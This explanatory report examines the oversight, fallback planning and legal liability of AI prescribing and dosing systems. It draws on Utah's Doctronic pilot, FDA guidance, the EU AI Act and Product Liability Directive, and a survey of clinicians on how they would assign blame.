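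It makes sense to require less authority to stop a system than to restart it, because a needless pause in routine renewals wastes some staff time, but a delay in stopping wrong doses can injure people. Software can impose the stricter modes automatically when an alarm goes off, but a person should approve the return to normal. This arrangement fails if people fear blame for a false alarm, so the hospital should treat reasonable but mistaken shutdowns as a normal part of running the system.

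### Planned changes to a model

Updating the model is often the right response, but it raises a regulatory problem. Feng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the FDA required approved algorithms to stay "locked", which prevents harmful updates but lets a model's performance decline as medicine changes. The agency now offers manufacturers a *predetermined change control plan*. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the FDA authorizes certain future changes when it first reviews the device, so the manufacturer doesn't have to file a new application for each.

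According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a change control plan should cover the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects. For a vancomycin dosing program, a plan might allow the manufacturer to refit the model every year on recent adult patients. The new version would have to do at least as well as the old one on 2,000 unseen cases, both overall and in patients with kidney disease, with no new severe errors. If it failed, the old version would stay in use. Extending the program to children would fall outside the plan and need a separate review.

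This is a sensible compromise for changes that a manufacturer can describe in advance. It works less well when a product depends on another company's general language model, because nobody can describe next year's model in detail. A plan could still commit the manufacturer to running a fixed set of tests before replacing the model. Such a plan doesn't cover changes in the patients, so the hospital has to keep its own charts.

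### What incident reports capture

A nurse can notice a problem in one patient that doesn't show up in charts. ECRI, a US nonprofit organization for patient safety, has collected reports of faulty medical devices since 1972. It extended its reporting network to AI in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Health workers can confidentially report a wrong output, whether or not it reached a patient. ECRI then investigates and tells them what it found.

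ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality and safety. In the past year, 31 percent had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 percent had not, and 35 percent weren't sure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey can't give an error rate because it counts people, not outputs. The 35 percent who weren't sure may be its most useful result, because staff can't report errors they don't recognize.

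US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, which keeps the reports in a public database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. More than 98 percent concerned fewer than five products. No report gave the location of the event, and 73 percent didn't indicate whether a health professional had filed them. Two reports recorded a death, but in both cases the relatives had given no reason to link it to the device.

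The reporting form is unsuited to many AI errors. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a device estimates an 80 percent chance of a disease for each of 100 patients, but only 30 of them have it. No single patient's result proves a malfunction, so there is nothing to report. A dosing system that gives everyone 10 percent too much would go unnoticed for the same reason.

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 1,401 reports on AI devices between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software or algorithms. One device that guides surgeons' instruments during sinus operations had eight reports in the roughly three years before its maker added AI and at least 100 afterwards. The increase could also reflect more operations or more diligent reporting. The company that now owns the device said the reports show only that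 it was in use when something went wrong.

Recalls are also slow. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices, half of them more than 458 days after authorization. A language model could go through several versions in that time. The most commonly reported problems with the recalled devices concerned how people used them, so monitoring only the model's accuracy would miss a common source of trouble.

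TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026) cites data from the Office of Inspector General which suggest that about half of patient harm goes unreported. That share probably varies with workload and fear of blame, so a hospital can't correct its count by simply doubling it. If staff report half of all injuries one year and a quarter the next, the recorded number falls by half even if just as many patients are hurt.

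### When everything stops

Hospitals sometimes lose all their computer systems at once. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England, including some that had no infected computers but disconnected their systems as a precaution. The University of Vermont's hospitals went about a month without their electronic records after an attack in October 2020. In May 2021, Ireland's public health service shut down all its computer systems to contain an attack, and recovery took about four months. These outages suggest that a plan to work on paper for only a few hours is inadequate, but they happened before AI prescribing, so they can't show how much harm the loss of an AI system would do.

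A *downtime procedure* sets out how staff work without the system. For drug dosing, each ward needs a recent printout of every patient's medicines, last doses, weight, allergies and kidney test results, because nobody can print it once the network is down. The ward also needs paper order forms, dose tables and a pharmacist's phone number. The printout has to come from the hospital's records, since a list from the AI system would repeat any error the system had made.

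Restarting the system after an outage is also risky. Suppose a nurse gives vancomycin at noon, during the outage, and records it on paper. When the system comes back at two o'clock, it has no record of the noon dose and recommends it, so the patient could get it twice. Staff should enter all doses given during the outage before the system is allowed to make new recommendations.

Drills can test whether these plans work. A useful drill would take place on a night shift, without network access, and measure how long staff take to produce a correct dose for a test patient. It should also cover restarting the system, which is easy to leave out. Drills also give clinicians some practice dosing by hand, a skill they may otherwise lose.

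### How many clinicians the fallback needs

Suppose a renewal service gets 10,000 requests a day and escalates 28 percent of them, the share in Utah's early results. At three minutes each, the reviews take:

10,000 × 0.28 × 3 minutes = 140 hours

That is 20 clinicians working seven hours each. If the system fails, people have to handle every request:

10,000 × 3 minutes = 500 hours

The service now needs about 72 clinicians but has only 20. Requiring clinicians to approve every case takes the same 500 hours even when the software is running, so the service can't realistically use that degraded mode either.

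Three minutes is probably optimistic in an outage, because the software no longer gathers the patient's history. At five minutes, the service would need about 120 clinicians. It can't count on borrowing them from other hospitals in the region if the same attack has hit them all. Waymo's remote workers faced a similar problem when their requests all arrived at once.

If only the usual 20 clinicians work during an outage, they can handle 2,800 requests a day, and the backlog grows by 7,200 a day, reaching 21,600 after three days. When the system returns, it escalates 28 percent of the backlog to clinicians, which adds about 300 hours of review to their normal load. Five extra clinicians would need almost nine days to finish that extra review.

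Few services could keep 52 clinicians in reserve, so the plan has to specify which requests can wait. Suppose that each day 500 requests need an answer the same day, 2,000 need one within three days, and 7,500 can wait a week. The usual 20 clinicians can handle the 2,500 more urgent requests with a little time left over. After about a week, though, the postponed requests start to come due at 7,500 a day. By then the service needs more staff, a working system, or another way to supply the drugs, such as the emergency refills that Utah's pharmacists can give.

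When the system is down, clinicians should sort waiting requests by how much medication each patient has left and how quickly a gap would do harm. Someone with two weeks of statins can wait. Someone who has run out of a blood thinner needs an answer the same day, and someone without insulin needs one within hours. A first dose of antibiotics for sepsis or a norepinephrine infusion should never be in this queue, because ward staff have to be able to give them without the system. Clinicians need to know each patient's drug and remaining supply, so the service should save a copy of that information outside the system every few hours. Without a copy, they will have to answer requests in the order they arrive.

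## Who answers for a harmful decision

In the earlier example, a hospital doctor stopped a man's lisinopril because his kidneys were failing. The man doesn't mention the hospital stay, and a telehealth company's AI agent renews the drug for 90 days. Lisinopril can raise blood potassium when the kidneys work poorly. Two weeks later his potassium is high enough to disturb his heart rhythm, and he spends ten days in intensive care. US law has few rules written for such a case, so a court would mostly apply older ones about careless professionals and dangerous products.

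### Six parties to one prescription

In a *malpractice* claim, the patient has to show that a clinician owed him a duty of care, gave worse care than a reasonable colleague would have, and injured him as a result. In a *product liability* claim, he argues that a product's design was unsafe or its warnings were inadequate.

| Party | Argument against them | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The agent should have checked hospital records | The patient left out the key fact |
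| Telehealth firm or hospital | It relied on the agent without adequate checks | A human renewal service would have made the same mistake |
| Reviewing clinician | She approved an unsafe drug | Nothing on her screen mentioned his kidneys |
| Pharmacist | He dispensed it without asking about recent illness | The prescription looked ordinary |
| Regulator | It allowed an unsafe service | Governments are usually immune from claims over licensing decisions |
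| Patient | He didn't mention his hospital stay | The chatbot's question was unclear |

US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the maker of a chatbot app go ahead, but that was an early ruling about a different kind of software. Makers of drugs and medical devices have also traditionally been able to argue that their duty was to warn the doctor, who then decided for the patient. That defense is much harder to use when no doctor made the decision.

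The malpractice claim depends on the standard of care, and Utah officials disagree about who should judge it. Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) explains that the licensing board considers itself best placed to assess whether a refill meets the standard, and that the state's AI office has already found that Doctronic's service does. In a lawsuit, expert witnesses usually establish the standard, so neither view would settle the case. If those experts testify that busy doctors approve such refills without looking at hospital records, the patient could lose even though a careful doctor would have caught the error.

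If several parties share the fault, the patient's compensation also depends on who can pay. Suppose the injury costs $400,000, and a jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the company, 20 percent to an independent reviewing doctor and 20 percent to the patient. Utah generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so the company owes $240,000 and the doctor $80,000. If the company is bankrupt, the patient gets only $80,000 from the doctor. In a state where each defendant can be liable for the whole award, the doctor might have to pay all $320,000.

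### What Utah's agreement settles

Doctronic is both the developer and the telehealth firm, which removes one possible dispute over who is responsible. Its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service and leaves injured patients free to seek any legal remedy against the company. The state waives only its own enforcement of licensing rules. Doctronic must also cover any claims or losses that the AI office and the licensing division incur because of the pilot.

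The terms for doctors are stranger, because a doctor's license is safer the less she does. The licensing division won't discipline a Doctronic doctor for a renewal if her only role is to be its named prescriber and she has no direct contact with the patient or another health professional. A doctor who examines the case and approves it seems to fall outside this protection. A doctor who takes a pharmacist's call about a suspicious renewal might also lose it, although the agreement relies on pharmacists to raise such concerns. The protection covers only discipline by the state, so even a doctor who never saw the case could be sued.

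Every prescription from Nolla's acne service similarly carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). A pharmacist can see from the name whom to call, but the name can also make a patient or a jury believe that the clinician made the decision.

The agreement doesn't cover what happens if the company tries to limit its liability by contract. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system. Courts in many states refuse to enforce such waivers for medical care, but a patient who doesn't know that may give up before asking a lawyer. The state could have forbidden the disclaimer as a condition of the pilot.

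When the service launched, Politico reported that Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance covering the AI itself, so that the system would have the same level of responsibility as a doctor. The insurance makes it more likely that a successful claim will be paid, but it doesn't establish who was at fault. The agreement requires the company to have adequate financial resources but doesn't require this insurance.

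Insurance limits designed for one doctor may also be too low for software. A common US malpractice policy pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year, which is reasonable for someone who makes mistakes one at a time. If a faulty update injured 40 patients at an average cost of $200,000, the total would be $8 million, and a policy with those limits would pay at most $3 million. Many policies also cover only claims made while they are in force. If a company closes after its pilot and hasn't bought an extension, a patient who discovers an injury later may find that no insurer covers the claim.

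### When advice becomes a medical device

Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* describes regulators and insurers as scrambling to separate tools that support clinical decisions from those that take them over. The federal government's current line is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from January. Software escapes regulation as a medical device only if it meets four conditions:

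1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and single test results.
3. It supports a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

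The agency's examples show how this applies to drugs:

| Software | Is it a device? |
|---|---|
| Warns a doctor that two drugs interact | No, if she can review the basis |
| Offers a doctor several options for intravenous fluids, based on daily blood tests | No, if she can review the basis |
| Warns staff that a patient may have sepsis | Yes |
| Calculates a patient's own mealtime insulin dose | Yes |

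A norepinephrine adviser would presumably count as a device, because the agency considers that clinicians who must act urgently have no time to check the reasoning. A vancomycin program that offers a pharmacist several doses and explains each could probably avoid regulation. Under the current guidance, the agency also won't enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the 2022 version drew criticism, including from the current chair of the Senate health committee, for conditions that arguably had no basis in the statute.

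Software can meet the fourth condition by enabling a clinician to check its output, even if she accepts a wrong dose without checking it, as doctors often did in the experiments. The developer can therefore avoid federal review and later blame the clinician for not checking. The FDA recognizes automation bias and suggests that some developers may need to test their design with users. Requiring such tests, with planted errors, would make the exemption much easier to defend.

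An agent that issues prescriptions itself doesn't meet the third condition, because it replaces the clinician's judgment. None of the FDA's examples is an autonomous prescriber, but LaRocco and colleagues also read the guidance as covering autonomous agents. They report that the FDA has cleared no autonomous prescribing service. An FDA spokesperson said the agency hasn't authorized any AI chatbot, according to the Utah news site KSL. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether they had sought federal permission.

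That argument is weaker than the company suggests. States do license doctors, but software that does a doctor's job can still be a device, and the FDA says its existing policies apply to device software meant for patients. Still, the agency has not publicly stopped the Utah pilot. It may also be relaxing its approach. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a policy of letting medical AI reach patients first and requiring proof of safety later. That account is secondhand and doesn't establish that any prescribing agent qualifies.

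The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), H.R. 238 in the U.S. Congress, would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if a state authorizes it to prescribe and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized it. PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the FDA routes that would qualify. The bill has hardly moved since January 2025. LegisLetter's *H.R. 238* (2026) shows no cosponsors, and Modern Action lists the bill's referral to a House committee as the latest action. Unless Congress passes it by early January 2027, when the current session ends, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

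H.R. 238 would accept an AI prescriber that has either federal premarket approval or 510(k) clearance. The bill wouldn't decide who pays for an injury, but the choice between these routes could. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the most demanding route, blocks many state-law claims about a device's design or warnings. The less demanding 510(k) clearance generally doesn't. A patient injured by the most thoroughly reviewed AI prescriber could therefore have the fewest claims against its maker, which would leave the hospital and the clinician easier to sue.

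### Human oversight and strict liability in Europe

The European Union has written rules for both oversight and compensation. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and bring it to a halt in a "safe state". The Act leaves developers and hospitals to work out what that state is, and for norepinephrine it is not simply "off". Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

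Article 14 requires the degree of human oversight to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It doesn't require a person to approve every prescription, so a company could argue that reviewing a sample each month is enough for antihistamines, though that would be harder to argue for blood thinners.

Most software that chooses treatments would count as high-risk, because EU law already requires an outside body to assess it as a medical device. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, a hospital can adopt Article 14 as good practice, but a patient injured by a dosing device in 2027 can't rely on it.

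The new Product Liability Directive will help patients sooner. It covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. The patient must prove that a defect caused an injury, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

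Two other provisions are especially relevant to AI prescribing. A developer remains liable for defects caused by its own updates. It also can't reduce what it owes the patient because someone else, such as a reviewing doctor, contributed to the injury, though it may be able to recover part of the money from that person afterwards. A solvent developer therefore carries more of the risk that another party can't pay, a risk that fell on the patient in the American example with a bankrupt company.

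A wrong prescription still doesn't prove a defect. The legal test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and the lisinopril agent did what its makers designed it to do. The patient's best argument would be that a renewal system for kidney-sensitive drugs is defective if it can't detect a hospital discharge. The directive also doesn't cover negligence by doctors or hospitals, which each country's own law governs. The European Commission proposed common rules to help people prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew them in 2025.

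### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, blame can fall on the nearest human, who had little control over it. That person then shields the system's reputation and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France 447, where early public discussion focused more on the pilots than on the automation that had shaped their task. In Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not Uber.

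The doctor who reviews AI renewals could easily end up in this position. She didn't choose the model, the drug list or the questions, and she may see only the agent's account of the conversation. If she had approved the lisinopril, her signature would be the easiest fact in the case to prove. But if her screen showed a recent kidney test far outside the normal range, she had the information and the power to stop the renewal, and calling her a crumple zone would excuse carelessness.

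Defenders of personal liability argue that it keeps reviewers attentive, and some experimental evidence supports this. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, had students monitor a simulated cockpit with an imperfect automated aid. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy showed less automation bias. In an earlier experiment by the same group with professional pilots, accountability imposed by the researchers had no such effect, but pilots who felt more accountable made fewer errors. Neither experiment involved lawsuits, which may come years after a decision. Personal liability also gives a doctor a strong reason to refuse to sign off on a system she distrusts, and a company can't easily replace a whole profession that refuses.

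Attention takes time, though, and reviewers rarely control how much of it they have. Suppose a pharmacist sees one error in 700 orders, as in the earlier example, and an extra minute per order would cut her miss rate from 30 to 20 percent. The chance that a given minute prevents an error from getting through is:

(0.30 − 0.20) / 700 = 1 in 7,000

She would have to work about 117 extra hours to stop one more error. If a missed error costs $50,000 on average, each extra minute still saves about $7, far more than the roughly $1.50 it costs to employ her. The extra time is worth paying for, but only her employer can provide it. Making the employer liable for the error gives it a reason to lengthen her shift and shorten the queue, which she can't do even if she is the one held liable.

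Personal liability can also push clinicians toward accepting an AI's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose decision had injured a patient. Each read one of four versions, in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual care and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favorably for accepting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting it brought no similar advantage. A wrong renewal usually looks like standard care, so a doctor worried about a jury may have a reason to approve it.

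In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found that people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality more harshly if the AI had detected it than if the AI had missed it too. Participants were less harsh when told how often the AI was wrong. Real verdicts could differ, because the participants read short descriptions and didn't hear lawyers or deliberate with other jurors. But the results suggest that a hospital should keep evidence of its system's false alarm rate, because a clinician who rejects an alert may need it in court.

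On balance, the best rule is to match liability to control. A reviewer should answer for ignoring a danger she could see and had time to assess. The company should answer for missing data, bad questions and impossible workloads, even if a person signed the prescription.

### What prescribers would accept

LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 US clinicians with prescribing authority, three quarters of them physicians, about AI that prescribes without a clinician's approval of each decision. For renewals of low-risk drugs, 23.5 percent supported it if the patient had no complex medical problems, and 14 percent if the patient did. Support was 5 percent or less for new prescriptions and for high-risk renewals. Most of these clinicians already used AI at work, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain the opposition.

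Of the respondents, 67.4 percent said they wouldn't permit AI prescribing without a calibrated mechanism for escalating cases when the AI's confidence was low. They also compared the safety of agents that escalate with that of an agent that never does, on a scale from much worse to much better. An agent with a calibrated mechanism scored 3.71 out of 5, and one with an uncalibrated mechanism scored 2.06. If 3 meant "no difference", they thought an uncalibrated mechanism was less safe than none, perhaps because it would create false confidence.

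Only 5.3 percent of respondents, about seven people, wanted AI companies to have the main responsibility for setting the escalation threshold. About 60 percent preferred a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body with mixed membership. Utah's arrangement falls somewhere between the two. The company proposed its own escalation rules, and the state accepted them but can demand changes. The state would need its own technical staff to judge whether a threshold is safe.

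The questions on blame used four versions of a case in which an agent issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. The agent's confidence was either low or high, and it either acted alone without revealing its confidence or escalated to a clinician who agreed with it. Respondents rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5. On average, they rated the three organizations (the developer, the regulator and the health system) more responsible than the two individuals (the clinician and the patient) in all four versions. The gap was smallest when the agent had low confidence and escalated to a clinician who agreed.

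That comparison may understate how responsible respondents thought clinicians were. Respondents consistently gave patients the lowest scores, even though the patients had consented to the AI, and this lowers the average for individuals. If the organizations scored 3, the clinician 4 and the patient 1, the individuals would average 2.5 and rank below the organizations, although the clinician had the highest score. LaRocco and colleagues write beside their chart that organizations ranked higher "in every scenario except when the agent escalates". The survey is therefore good evidence that clinicians blame organizations when an agent acts alone, but much weaker evidence that they excuse a colleague who approved the decision.

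Clinicians got 0.16 points less blame for approving a confident agent's decision than for approving an unsure agent's. The researchers interpret this as a sign that clinicians accept more responsibility when they know about the uncertainty. That may be true, but the difference is small. Between the first and second pairs of cases, the survey also changed both whether the agent revealed its confidence and whether a clinician took part, so comparing those pairs can't show which change mattered.

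Most respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Even if the sample had been random, the true share of prescribers could be anywhere from about 17 to 31 percent, not exactly 23.5 percent. Clinicians also have an interest in who gets the blame, and one wrote that they would never want to use AI if it left them with any liability. Patients or potential jurors might answer differently, and no survey can establish what the law should be.

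### The records a fair decision needs

Without records, the simplest evidence of who is responsible is a signature. LaRocco and colleagues distinguish documents that describe a model's average performance, which regulators already ask for, from traces of individual decisions, which regulators generally don't ask for. Dividing the blame for one injury requires a trace of the decision that led to it.

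| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The patient's answers, the pharmacy data and when the agent retrieved them | Was the warning sign missing, or did the agent ignore it? |
| Versions of the model, its instructions and the drug database | Did an update cause the error, and who else got the same version? |
| Stated confidence and the threshold in force | Should the agent have escalated? |
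| The exact screen the reviewer saw | Could she have noticed the danger? |
| How long she had it open, and how many cases were waiting | Did she look, and did her employer give her time to? |

Suppose the log shows that the man mentioned his hospital stay but the agent left it out of its summary, and the reviewer approved the case after 40 seconds. Most of the fault then lies with the developer. If the summary had put the hospital stay in the first line and she had approved the case after four seconds with three cases waiting, much more of the fault would be hers. If 300 cases had been waiting and her quota was one every ten seconds, the same four-second approval would suggest that her employer was mainly at fault. Viewing time is only a rough measure of attention, since a screen can stay open while the reviewer answers the phone.

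The agent's explanation is a poor substitute for these records, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had no influence on its answer. Investigators need the original inputs and the same model version to rerun the case, preferably many times, because the answer may vary. They cannot do this if the supplier has retired the model. A hospital's contract should therefore require the supplier to keep old versions available for as long as patients can sue.

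Retention periods are often too short for this. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, unless other law requires more, while the Product Liability Directive gives patients three years to sue from when they should have known about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. In Utah, Doctronic must log every decision point and make the logs available for review, but its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets no retention period. The agreement also exempts the AI from the usual duty of telehealth providers to keep medical records and give patients access to them. This is odd, because the agreement preserves the man's right to sue, and that duty would most help him prove his case. Privacy law may still entitle him to some of his data.

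The party that holds the log often has the most to lose from what it shows. One remedy is to compute a short code, called a *hash*, from each day's log and deposit it with the state. Any later change to the log would produce a different code, so an auditor could detect tampering without the state having to store patients' data. The hash can't reveal events that were never logged, but auditors could find unlogged renewals by comparing the logs with pharmacies' own records. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports that Utah's AI office says it is exploring third-party auditors and a standard auditing process.
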